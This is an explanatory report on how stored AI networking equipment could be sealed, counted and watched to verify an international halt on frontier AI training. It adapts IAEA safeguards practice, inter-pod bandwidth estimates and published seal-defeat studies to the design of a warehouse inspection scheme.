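# Tamper-evident seals and surveillance for stored AI networking equipment

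## What would be stored, and what must seals and cameras prove?

Sealed storage of AI networking equipment could be used to check that states are keeping an agreement to halt or cap the training of the most advanced AI models. The parties would remove the devices that connect AI chips into large clusters, store them in declared warehouses, and let outside inspectors monitor them with seals, cameras and periodic counts. The methods come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The idea comes from nuclear de-alerting, in which a state makes its weapons slower to launch, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles.

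Nobody has built such a system for AI hardware. The existing material consists of nuclear practice, a few proposals for slowing the links between AI chips, and one detailed draft treaty that mentions idle hardware and seals.

### Accelerators and the network between them

An accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU, that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. A single accelerator cannot hold a frontier model in its memory or train one in a useful time, so developers split the work across many. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) puts the number needed at tens of thousands.

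There are several ways to split the work, and they put different loads on the network. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and works through its own batch of text. At the end of the batch, each group has a set of gradients, which are proposed corrections to the model, one for each parameter. The groups average their gradients before starting the next batch to keep their copies identical. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next group. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, which requires such fast exchanges that it is normally done only among closely wired accelerators.

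Switches and optical transceivers carry this traffic over longer distances. A switch has many ports and routes data between the machines in a cluster. An optical transceiver is a small plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light for a fibre link, and back. Copper is often good enough inside a rack of machines, but links between racks use fibre and need a transceiver at each end, so a cluster has far more transceivers than switches.

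Without fast links, accelerators spend most of their time waiting. NVIDIA's *What Teams Move to When Standard Networks Can't Handle AI Training* warns that a congested network can leave expensive accelerators idle. NVIDIA sells networking equipment, so its claim deserves some skepticism, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), who have nothing to sell, largely agree. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, they call high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and therefore a good place to check compliance.

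Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, needs much less bandwidth between machines. Each copy of the model takes in text and puts out text, and needs nothing from the other copies. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two machines with two accelerators each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) between the machines, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second (KB/s), roughly 100,000 times less. This was a small test, but their rough estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, shows a similar gap, with more than 100 GB/s for training and about 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s) for a 72-accelerator unit doing inference.

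So a government that wants to stop large training runs but keep existing AI services running has a reason to remove networking equipment and leave the accelerators in place.

### Limiting the links in place

Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the fullest version of this idea in an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, under the heading "Networking Equipment Interconnect Limits". They would divide a data centre into pods of about 128 accelerators. Links inside a pod would run at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) or more, but traffic between pods could not exceed about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), which is slower than an ordinary home connection. The aim is to deter large training runs by making them take roughly 100 times longer.

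The 1 Mb/s figure comes from a calculation for one real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, most of whose training used 128 accelerators per copy. At two bytes for each of its 405 billion parameters, the gradients come to about 810 gigabytes. Dividing that by the 6.2 seconds a batch took gives about 131 GB/s in each direction for training. The inference calculation starts with the highest throughput Meta reported, 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per second on 16 accelerators. Scaling that up to a full pod and allowing 17 bits per token gives 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than training.

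A cheater would not train in the standard way, however. Scher and Thiergart assume that a determined developer could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold as well. The limit has to fit in the gap that remains:

| Traffic in or out of one pod, each way | Rate |
|---|---|
| Training, full gradients after every batch | 131 GB/s |
| Training, exchanges 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller | 13.1 MB/s |
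| Proposed limit (1 Mb/s) | 125 KB/s |
| Inference on text | 85 KB/s |

At the limit, an exchange that the cheater wants to finish every ten minutes takes about 18 hours, so a two-month training run would take more than sixteen years. Pipeline parallelism needs less bandwidth, but by a separate estimate, a model spread over 128 pods would process only about 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's training. Even if compression and similar techniques made it a further 100 times faster, it would be about 2,000 times too slow to match that rate.

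The two 100-fold allowances are guesses, and Scher and Thiergart present the whole calculation as an illustration. The limit is close to what inference needs, so there is little room to tighten it if training methods become more efficient.

Enforcement would rely on special networking equipment with a slow and a fast setting that an inspector can tell apart by looking. Random inspections and security cameras would confirm which setting is in use. The fast setting is needed because loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Operators would get a burst of full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden channels. A concealed radio as fast as a 5G phone, around 500 Mb/s, might be enough to let a pod join a distributed training run, so Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks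 radio signals.

They acknowledge that the main weakness of a limit imposed through networking equipment is that it disappears when somebody changes the equipment. They see this as partly an advantage, because the parties could lift the limit if large training runs became safe, and an easy exit may make it easier to sign up. But they also write that a party could very easily break such an agreement after a change of domestic priorities, citing the US withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. They think a restriction meant to last decades would need something more permanent.

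### Taking the links away

The obvious next step is to remove the equipment, and a few people have come close to proposing this. Scher and Thiergart mention in passing that unplugging cables "would work", though they doubt it as a long-term solution. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer proposes disconnecting the high-speed cables between racks and installing copper links that run at internet speeds, about 100 MB/s. He thinks governments could do this securely with a year's lead time, but he does not discuss where the old equipment would go or who would guard it.

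The wider literature has the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorises the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five of the eight include limits on bandwidth or latency, and five include tamper-proof cameras, but no category covers storage of removed networking equipment. Newer technical work also concentrates on running clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, deals with recording traffic on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. We found no published scheme for sealed warehouses of networking equipment, though one may exist. The claims below about such warehouses are therefore inferred from related proposals and from nuclear practice.

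An inspector has less to establish once the equipment is in a crate. When devices are operating under a limit, the inspector needs to know at all times how much data passes through and around them, which is hard to establish from outside. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software version "trivially spoofable", because the party under inspection runs the meter. A switch in a crate carries no data, so the inspector only has to know that it is still there and still the same switch, and can check this without access to anyone's models, code or customer traffic.

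Storage also takes longer to reverse than a two-position device, which a technician can switch from slow to fast in seconds. Trucks have to empty the warehouse, and then people have to refit and test a great many links. The length of the delay depends on how long reinstallation takes.

Removal creates a design problem that the two-speed device avoids. The pods still need some connection for inference, and somebody still has to load models onto them. Clymer's 100 MB/s would load the Llama model in a little over two hours, but it is also more than seven times the 13.1 MB/s in the table above, so low-communication training could run over the replacement cable. A removal scheme would therefore need a far slower everyday link and some supervised way of bringing models in, perhaps on disks. Clymer doubts that slow links alone would do much to limit reinforcement learning, a kind of training that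 consists largely of inference.

A sealed crate also cannot show what is now plugged into the ports the equipment inside came from. The owner might have connected another device that never entered the inventory, so warehouse inspections could not replace visits to the data centres.

### What the draft agreement provides

The closest thing to a legal basis is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA accelerator.

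The treaty defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment along with chips, power supplies and cooling, so networking equipment is also subject to the power-off rule in Article VII, on monitoring the use of chips. If the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance that AI hardware is free of prohibited work, the owner must power it off, and inspectors or some other approved method must continually verify that it stays off. The article lists tamper-proof cameras among the permitted methods and allows the technical body to restrict bandwidth between chips.

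Read literally, Article VII might require a party to switch off its networking equipment and accept cameras pointed at it, but not to take the equipment out of the racks. A powered-off cluster with its network still attached can restart as soon as someone restores the power. Storage would also require disconnecting the networking equipment and removing it from the racks.

Article V would provide some of the records a warehouse scheme needs. Within 120 days, each party must submit a register of its chip clusters, listing the type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the associated interconnects. Parties must update the register at least every 90 days. The requirements for 14 days' notice before a transfer and supervised destruction of surplus items are narrower, applying to AI chips. A switch detached from its cluster could apparently be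 transferred without notice, so a storage scheme would have to close that gap.

Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent, reporting that it has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. They caution that precedents in general show that a measure can be carried out, not that it will be effective. That caution applies here because the number of seals in use doesn't show how often seals have caught anyone.

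Scher and colleagues also considered destroying AI chips, which would slow a violator down, but judged that the gain was not clearly worth the cost. Storing the networking equipment is a middle option between destroying the chips and monitoring their use. The hardware survives and the accelerators can keep serving existing models, but resuming large-scale training takes longer than it would if the equipment were still installed.

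### Withdrawal, swap and open breakout

The IAEA uses the term "containment and surveillance" for the seals, physical barriers, cameras and sensors that show whether items were touched or moved between inspections. A tamper-indicating seal shows afterwards that somebody got in, but it does not keep anyone out. Together, these tools should provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that items already verified are still the same and still in place. If the record has no gaps, inspectors do not need to examine the whole stock again at each visit.

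Someone can remove equipment from a warehouse in three ways, each of which leaves different evidence. Suppose inspectors have counted the transceivers there and sealed them in 500 crates.

In a withdrawal, the owner takes equipment out without declaring it. For example, staff might open a dozen crates one night and drive the contents away, leaving broken seals, perhaps some camera footage, and a shortfall in the count. If they are skilled, they might fit counterfeit seals or tamper with the recording. The shortfall is harder to hide, because they can remove it only by putting something back before the inspectors look.

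In a swap, the owner removes equipment and leaves a substitute so that the count still matches. Transceivers are well suited to this because an empty housing with a plausible label may pass a quick look. Seals and footage can still reveal the swap, but a count can't, so the inspector has to examine the device itself. The device therefore needs a unique identifier, which is an added or intrinsic feature that is too hard to copy or transfer. A swap is harder to detect if it happens before storage begins and the owner delivers dummies on the first day. The seals and cameras would then provide an unbroken record of the dummies, and only a check at intake would expose them.

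With both of these, the timing of detection matters as much as the trace. A camera that transmits its pictures might raise an alarm within minutes, but an ordinary seal or a hand count reveals nothing until the next visit. If inspectors come every three months and the theft takes place the day after they leave, the evidence goes unseen for nearly three months, which may be too late. An alarm has to leave the other side enough time to act within the response window, which runs from the start of a violation to the point after which a response no longer restores that side's position.

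The amount of missing equipment also matters. A few missing transceivers could join two or three pods, which would breach the rules but would not create a frontier training cluster. The scheme must detect the loss of a "quantity of concern", the amount of equipment needed to connect a cluster large enough to break the agreement. This is the counterpart of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material.

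In an open breakout, the state cuts the seals, sends the inspectors home and loads the equipment onto trucks. The other parties know within hours, so seals and cameras add little. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own treaty's methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, in the end, action to disrupt the project. The important factor in an open breakout is how long the state needs to get its clusters working again.

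A state could also try to disguise deliberate interference as a series of accidents. For example, the cameras might shut off in what the state calls a power failure, a forklift might damage forty seals, and the state might delay access for a week, citing safety. Inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge but have no proof that any transceiver had left the building. They would have to count and identify the affected stock again, and the other parties would have to decide how to treat the week without access.

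## How does the IAEA combine seals, cameras and counts?

When a seal breaks or a camera fails, IAEA inspectors remeasure the material. They do not treat the failure as proof that anything is missing, because seals break by accident and power supplies fail. Remeasurement is the last step of a cycle that starts with the state's own accounting records.

### From declaration to re-measurement

The operator of a nuclear site keeps accounts for each "material balance area", a zone whose boundaries let staff measure everything that enters or leaves. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, listing every item or batch on hand, and the state reports the result. Between inventories the operator adds receipts and subtracts shipments, which gives a running figure called the book inventory. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the gap between the two as "material unaccounted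 for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X the additions, Y the removals, and PE the physical inventory at the end. For example, a warehouse that starts with 10,000 transceivers, receives 400 and ships out 150 with permission has a book figure of 10,250. If staff then count 10,230 on the shelves, 20 are unaccounted for.

Next, inspectors check whether the operator's figures are true. They audit the records, but an operator who has taken material may leave the books unchanged, in which case only a check of the material itself will reveal the loss. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes three levels of checking. Counting finds missing items. Weighing and radiation measurements, accurate to a few per cent, find items with some of their material missing. Laboratories analyse samples, typically with an error below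 1%, to detect small amounts removed over a long period.

After inspectors verify a container, they seal it and may also set up a camera, so that they can still rely on their finding after they leave. A seal joins the moving parts of an enclosure, such as its lid and body. Inspectors later examine the seal, its wire or fibre loop, and the enclosure itself, because someone could replace a crate's back panel without disturbing the seal. They can also seal material they have not yet verified, to "freeze" it until they can measure it.

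At the next visit, inspectors update the book figure, check the seals and review the pictures. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, software picks out the images that contain movement, and inspectors compare those with what the operator reported doing. A crane moving at three in the morning is harmless if the operator declared a transfer for that night. Some equipment also transmits its data between visits. Under the standard agreement, a state gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but the IAEA may carry out some inspections without notice.

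If the seals and recordings are in order, inspectors rely on their earlier finding and measure less. If not, they verify again whatever the failed device was protecting. A state that breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency has to notify the IAEA by the fastest means available. The same order applies after a much bigger interruption. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported that inspectors returning to Iran would first aim to see whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

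### Why accountancy comes first

The IAEA glossary calls accountancy a measure "of fundamental importance" and describes containment and surveillance as complementary to it. The IAEA (2014) also kept accountancy, verified in the field, at the core of the system in a document on planning inspections state by state.

Inspectors need to be able to measure again, mainly because a seal can only preserve an earlier finding, even a mistaken one. Cameras have a similar limit, since they record movement around a container but not its contents. Measuring again also lets inspectors resolve false alarms. Otherwise, each innocent seal failure would leave part of the stock permanently unverified.

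Seals and cameras save labour. The standard agreement caps routine inspection of a sealed store at 50 person-days a year (a person-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector). For a plant holding plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the cap is at least 450 person-days.

The IAEA accepts a seal in place of an annual measurement of the fuel in some power reactor cores. These reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, so a calendar year can pass in which nobody opens the core. Inspectors still do their annual verification of everything else, and they verify the fuel in the core when the operator next opens it. A warehouse of sealed transceivers would need a fairly similar arrangement, but it would have to schedule its own openings because it has no refuelling to guarantee that somebody eventually looks inside.

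### Two measures on one item

Some material, such as spent fuel sealed into a storage container, is very hard to verify again. The IAEA normally applies two containment and surveillance measures to each such item. It also typically pairs its COBRA seal, which closes with a fibre-optic cable, with an ordinary metal cap seal.

Suppose a skilled team has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of two measures unnoticed. If the measures are independent, its chance of getting past both is one in a hundred. Two different seals on the same lid are not independent, because a thief who comes in through the side of the crate avoids both. A seal and a camera are a better pair, but one corrupt technician who services both could undo most of the advantage.

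The second measure also helps when nobody is cheating. If a forklift tears off a seal but camera footage clearly shows that the crate stayed closed, inspectors may not need to open it. The glossary lists both benefits: more confidence in the results and less need to verify again.

These benefits conflict, though. If inspectors re-verify whenever either measure fails, a thief has to defeat both. But if they accept the crate whenever one of the two is still good, a thief can break the seal openly, pass it off as accidental damage, and then only has to fool the camera. The chance of success is then one in ten again. For transceivers, which people can open and inspect without radiation shielding, re-verifying after any failure looks practical, at least when failures are rare.

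### How much, how soon and how surely

Inspectors cannot guarantee that they will detect the loss of a single gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA plans around the "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for losses in conversion and manufacturing.

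The companion figure is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal weapon components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | as above | 1–3 weeks |
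| Either one in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Both columns are based on physics and chemistry. The quantities depend on how much fissile material a bomb needs, and the times depend on how much processing the material still needs. Spent fuel takes months because somebody has to separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste, while plutonium metal only needs shaping.

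The significant quantity values are still debated. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg for plutonium. It also notes that one significant quantity of uranium enriched to just under the 20% threshold could, after further enrichment, yield about three significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium.

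The conversion times assume that all the plants already exist, the staff have practised on dummy components, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are built and tested. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

Under a timeliness goal, inspectors must check often enough to conclude that nobody has abruptly removed a significant quantity. The shorter the conversion time, the more often they must check. A separate quantity goal covers the whole period between inventories, including slow theft of many small amounts. In the newer plans that the IAEA draws up for each state, a target can be a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a set period.

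That chance is the detection probability, and it depends on the inspector picking a falsified item and the test then exposing it. The IAEA commonly sizes its samples to give a low (20%), medium (50%) or high (90%) chance of picking a falsified item. According to the glossary, the detection probability actually achieved may be lower. If a sample has a 90% chance of including a single dummy, and the test recognises only half of all dummies, the detection probability is 45%.

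A 90% chance of detection still leaves one chance in ten of missing the loss. Even at 20%, a state planning a theft has to weigh the consequences of being caught, and repeated inspections raise the chance of detection if the evidence persists. Three independent inspections at 20% each would detect a lasting shortfall about 49% of the time, but the later ones may come after the material has gone into a weapon.

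The IAEA has not always met its own goals. In 2000, it fully met its quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities it counted with material directly usable in weapons, and its timeliness goals at 85%, according to figures that FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, took from the agency's annual report. Missing a goal means that inspectors could not support the conclusion they wanted, not that they found a theft. The parties to an AI agreement should expect similar shortfalls, and would need to decide in advance what to do about a warehouse where inspectors missed their target.

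### The size of the system

The latest totals, for 2025, are nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals, according to an IAEA video cited in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2024, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA's summary of its safeguards statement for that year.

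Seal totals from different years seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things:

| Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 19,662 | Seals taken off and then verified |
| 2009 | 8,532 | Seals verified in place |
| About 2016 | Over 23,000 | Seals installed at nuclear facilities |
| About 2016 | About 16,000 a year | Metal cap seals alone, distributed and verified |
| 2025 | Over 24,000 | Seals verified during the year |

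The 23,000 that Scher and colleagues cite for their treaty is therefore the number of seals installed, while the 2025 figure is the number verified in a year. The two 2009 figures add up to 28,194 checks, so if the 2025 total covers both kinds, the IAEA now verifies somewhat fewer seals than in 2009. The number of cameras has risen from 1,133 in 2009 to nearly 1,400.

These totals give a rough idea of how much work a warehouse scheme would take. The 500-crate warehouse from the earlier example, with one seal per crate and a visit every three months, would need 2,000 seal checks a year. A dozen such warehouses would match the IAEA's worldwide total for 2025. Under the nuclear cap of 50 person-days, two inspectors would have about six days per visit, which is probably enough to check 500 seals but not to open many crates.

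Sealing whole rooms or shipping containers would cut the number of seals. But if one seal covers forty crates and it breaks, inspectors have to verify all forty again. The best grouping depends on how often seals fail and how long a crate takes to verify.

### What carries over to networking equipment

In one respect, transceivers are easier to account for than nuclear material. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, which flows through tanks and pipes, and every measurement of it has some error. The IAEA expects the material balance at such a plant to be uncertain by about 1%. At full capacity, Japan's Rokkasho plant would process 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a single annual balance would be uncertain by about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors reduce the problem with continuous monitoring and more frequent balances but cannot remove it.

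A store of separate items has no such noise, so its MUF should be zero. Any other figure means a bookkeeping mistake or a missing item. If 20 of 10,250 transceivers are missing, measurement error can't explain the difference.

Counting items doesn't protect against substitutes, or against what the IAEA calls borrowing, in which a state moves material from one site to another so that inspectors count it twice. Transceivers are small and easy to truck between sites, so a state with a week's notice could easily restock a warehouse. The IAEA's measures against borrowing include inspecting several sites at once and arriving at short notice. If each networking device has a unique identifier, inspectors can also prevent double counting by recording it.

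Inspectors have to rely more on identifying individual items here than in nuclear practice, because a transceiver has no equivalent of the gamma rays and neutrons that uranium and plutonium emit. One IAEA instrument counts the neutrons from a canister to help determine how much plutonium is in it. If a seal fails, inspectors can still establish that the plutonium is there, and it doesn't matter whether it is the same plutonium as last year. A switched-off transceiver emits nothing that identifies it as a transceiver. Inspectors could plug it in and test it, or match its identifier to the record from the day it arrived, although that match is only as reliable as the check done at intake.

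The quantity of concern for networking equipment is less stable than the nuclear significant quantity it is modeled on. A significant quantity can stay fixed for decades because the properties of plutonium do not change. The number of links that a forbidden training run needs depends on the training method, and developers have a strong incentive to use fewer. Scher and Thiergart's bandwidth limit already rests on guesses about how far a cheat could cut the traffic between pods. If a cheat could cut it further, a smaller theft would be enough, and inspections designed around the old number would miss it. The parties would therefore have to agree on a number and on who may lower it, how quickly, and on what evidence.

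The closest equivalent to conversion time is the time needed to reinstall the equipment and get a cluster training again. Reinstallation has no physical minimum comparable to the one that chemistry sets for spent fuel, and more technicians can shorten it. The IAEA's pessimistic assumptions seem worth copying. An inspectorate would assume that the fibre is still in place, the racks are waiting and the crews have rehearsed. It would then base the interval between visits on how long reinstallation would take under those conditions, rather than on how long an ordinary installation takes.

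## How do tamper-indicating seals work, and how far can they be trusted?

An inspector returning to a sealed crate has to confirm that the seal hasn't been opened and that it is the same seal inspectors left there. Without the second check, a thief could cut off the seal, empty the crate and attach a new seal of the same make. A printed serial number isn't enough, because a counterfeiter can copy it. The IAEA's long-term seals therefore have either a random physical pattern, which the agency records at the start, or a secret key in their electronics.

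### The main types of seal

The metal cap seal, which the IAEA has used since the 1960s, is a two-part button about 2 centimetres across. An inspector threads a wire through the crate's hasp and two holes in the seal's base, knots it, and snaps a copper cap over the knot. The identifying marks are inside the cap, where technicians have dripped molten solder, scratched it as it hardened and photographed the result. The closed cap hides these marks, so to check the seal an inspector has to cut the wire, attach a new seal and take the old one back to headquarters in Vienna. Each seal can be used only once, because a technician there has to cut it open to compare the marks with the photograph and examine the knot.

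Weichselbraun, an anthropologist who studied this routine as an intern at the IAEA, writes in *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* (2019) that a metal seal costs up to $40 in total, of which only $3 is material. Heidi Smartt, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the material costs perhaps a dollar and that about two staff examine the returned seals. If Smartt meant two full-time employees for 18,000 seals a year, that is roughly 12 minutes of staff time per seal.

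The IAEA's replacement is the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS), a loop seal of aluminium and polycarbonate with a unique pattern etched into its surface. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect* (2022), inspectors attach the seal without tools, take three reference photographs through a special lens, and enter the seal's location in the same software. On a later visit they photograph it again and compare the pictures on the spot, so they learn of a problem immediately. The FVPS was still gradually replacing the metal cap in mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

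Inspectors can also check the COBRA seal on site. Its loop is a bundle of plastic optical fibres, and the seal body encloses both ends so that the strands settle into a random arrangement. An inspector shines light into the ends, photographs the pattern and compares it with the image taken at installation. A newer version also has reflective metal particles scattered through the plastic body. A COBRA seal costs about $100. Inspectors can check it repeatedly without removing it, but the IAEA describes only its electronic seals as reusable.

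None of these seals shows when somebody opened the crate. To record that, the IAEA uses the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), which sends a pulse of laser light around a fibre loop about eight times a second and stores the date, time and duration of every opening. Inspectors read the record with a dedicated device, or the IAEA can collect it remotely. Secret keys inside the housing authenticate the data. If anyone opens or drills into the housing, the electronics erase the keys and the seal becomes unusable. The main batteries last two years, and an emergency battery with a life of about ten years powers the erasure if the main power fails. Electronic seals cost up to a few thousand dollars each. By mid-2025 the IAEA had begun replacing EOSS with a newer model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, at eight facilities in four states.

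The IAEA limits its own adhesive seal to jobs of 24 hours or less, so security tape is probably a poor choice for stored boxes of transceivers. A Sandia prototype that turns brown when air gets into it is more promising for a warehouse. The stain is easy to see within a day, so a camera in the room might pick it up months before the next visit. Sandia's researchers worked from the IAEA's published requirements, but the agency is not a customer.

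### How the seals fared against practised attackers

Roger Johnston led a team whose job was to attack seals, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, both US national laboratories. The team counted a seal as defeated if they could get past it without leaving a sign that an inspector would notice.

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports successful attacks on all 79 seals studied, none of which contained electronics. Some were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The count had reached 94 by the time of Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997), which reports 132 successful entries. The quickest took three seconds and the slowest two hours, with an average of four minutes. An extra dollar on the price of a seal added less than a second to the time needed to defeat it.

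Electronic seals did not do much better. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 seals, including some expensive, high-tech ones, and again all were defeated quickly. A few years later, Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* gave a figure of 244 seals, about 19% of which had some role in nuclear safeguards. The counts of 94, 198 and 244 look like running totals for one growing collection, so they should not be added together. The 2002 abstract describes its 198 seals as additional to the earlier 94, but those two counts sum to 292, which is more than the later figure of 244.

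The published totals don't show how any particular IAEA seal performed, and the Argonne page was online by 2008, well before the FVPS existed. Argonne's defeat times are for someone who has already practised the attack, so they exclude the time it took to devise it. But they are also for one person working alone with simple tools, and a government could do much better.

The IAEA's seal technicians told Weichselbraun that they consider the metal seal very robust because nobody has defeated it yet. Weichselbraun contrasts this with Johnston's remark that, by definition, nobody detects a defeated seal. Johnston's logic seems right, because inspectors would see a clean record whether everyone was honest or someone had a method that worked every time. Deliberate attempts by a friendly team to defeat a seal are better evidence, and the IAEA has an independent body assess each sealing system for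 weaknesses before authorising it.

How far a seal can be trusted also depends on whom it is meant to catch. In a 2003 article for the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Johnston and Maerli criticized the IAEA for adopting the metal seal and another design from domestic American use with little or no change. A company that seals its own storeroom is worried about a dishonest employee or a burglar, but under a treaty the suspect is the government that controls the building, which has months alone with the seals and can call on national laboratories.

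The data from electronic seals must also be protected. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, argued that tamper-indicating seals and standard encryption do not give enough security against combined physical and electronic attacks, and proposed a different cipher. An attacker who extracted an electronic seal's keys without triggering their erasure could forge a log showing no tampering.

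### What careful use can fix

In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, Johnston (2001) argued that most existing seals were highly vulnerable but that better designs, or better use of the same designs, could change this. The 1997 release recommended cheap changes to how people make, attach and inspect seals, and teaching inspectors the most likely attacks so that they know what to look for. It also said that a defeated seal does not mean the whole security programme has failed.

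In a passage Weichselbraun quotes, the Argonne team writes that "with a good protocol, a modest seal can provide excellent security," while a sophisticated seal used carelessly may be worse than useless if people trust it. Their protocol covers everything from buying seals and storing the blanks to record-keeping, training and disposal. Storage and disposal matter because a counterfeiter could use blank or used seals as samples. *DC Velocity*, a logistics magazine, passed the same advice on to shippers, who often buy the most advanced seal they can find and assume the cargo is safe.

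New IAEA inspectors practise tying three square knots inside the metal seal, and then have to do it in a hot reactor building with gloves on. If technicians in Vienna later find a slip knot, they can no longer rely on the seal to have shown tampering, and the agency can lose its record of what was inside even if nobody went near the container.

This reply depends on people acting on it, and Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco found that users almost never made the simple changes that would have helped. A new inspectorate for AI hardware could at least build those changes in from the start. In *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*, Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010) describe having people try to defeat a seal while engineers are still designing it, which is how the IAEA got an improved adhesive seal. They concede that this adds cost and delays deployment, and an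 inspectorate set up in a hurry might be tempted to skip it.

### A sealing plan for one warehouse

The warehouse from the earlier sections has 500 crates. Suppose each crate holds 200 transceivers, ten crates fit on a pallet under a rigid cover, and ten pallets fit in a locked cage. That makes 100,000 transceivers in five cages behind one door. Inspectors could put seals at any of these levels.

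The table is based on three illustrative assumptions: it takes one minute to unpack a transceiver, check it and put it back; a thief wants the contents of 12 crates; and each seal the thief tampers with has a 5% chance of showing a mark that inspectors notice.

| Seal on each | Seals | Work to recheck after one breach | Seals to beat for 12 crates | Chance of a noticeable mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
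| Crate | 500 | 0.4 person-days | 12 | 46% |
| Pallet | 50 | 4 person-days | 2 | 10% |
| Cage | 5 | 42 person-days | 1 | 5% |
| Door | 1 | 208 person-days | 1 | 5% |

If the store has only a door seal, the quarterly check takes minutes, but a forklift accident that breaks the seal would mean rechecking 100,000 transceivers. That would take more than four times the 50 person-days a year that the nuclear rules allow for a sealed store. Even if the transceivers were in separately sealed cages, rechecking one cage after its seal broke would take most of the 50 days.

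Putting more crates under one seal does not increase the average amount of rechecking. If each seal has a 1% chance of accidental damage in a year, sealing 500 crates individually means rechecking about five of them a year. With one seal on the door instead, there is a 1% chance each year of having to recheck all 500, which also averages five. But an inspectorate can plan for five crates a year, whereas it would struggle to find the staff for 500 at once.

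Sealing every crate takes more routine work. Replacing a metal seal on each crate at every quarterly visit would cost up to $80,000 a year. COBRA seals would cost about $50,000 to install, and inspectors could then check them in place. Electronic seals on every crate might cost well over a million dollars and would need about 250 battery changes a year. Checking 500 seals on site would take about two person-days per visit, assuming two minutes a crate, which is a guess.

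The best arrangement is probably an electronic seal on the door or on each cage, and a cheap passive seal on every crate. If a forklift accidentally breaks the door seal, inspectors can check 500 crate seals instead of 100,000 transceivers. A thief who breaks the door seal openly and blames an accident still has to defeat 12 crate seals. The fibre on an EOSS, an electronic seal, can be over a kilometre long and could run through the hasps of a whole row of crates, but a break in the loop would put every crate in that row in doubt.

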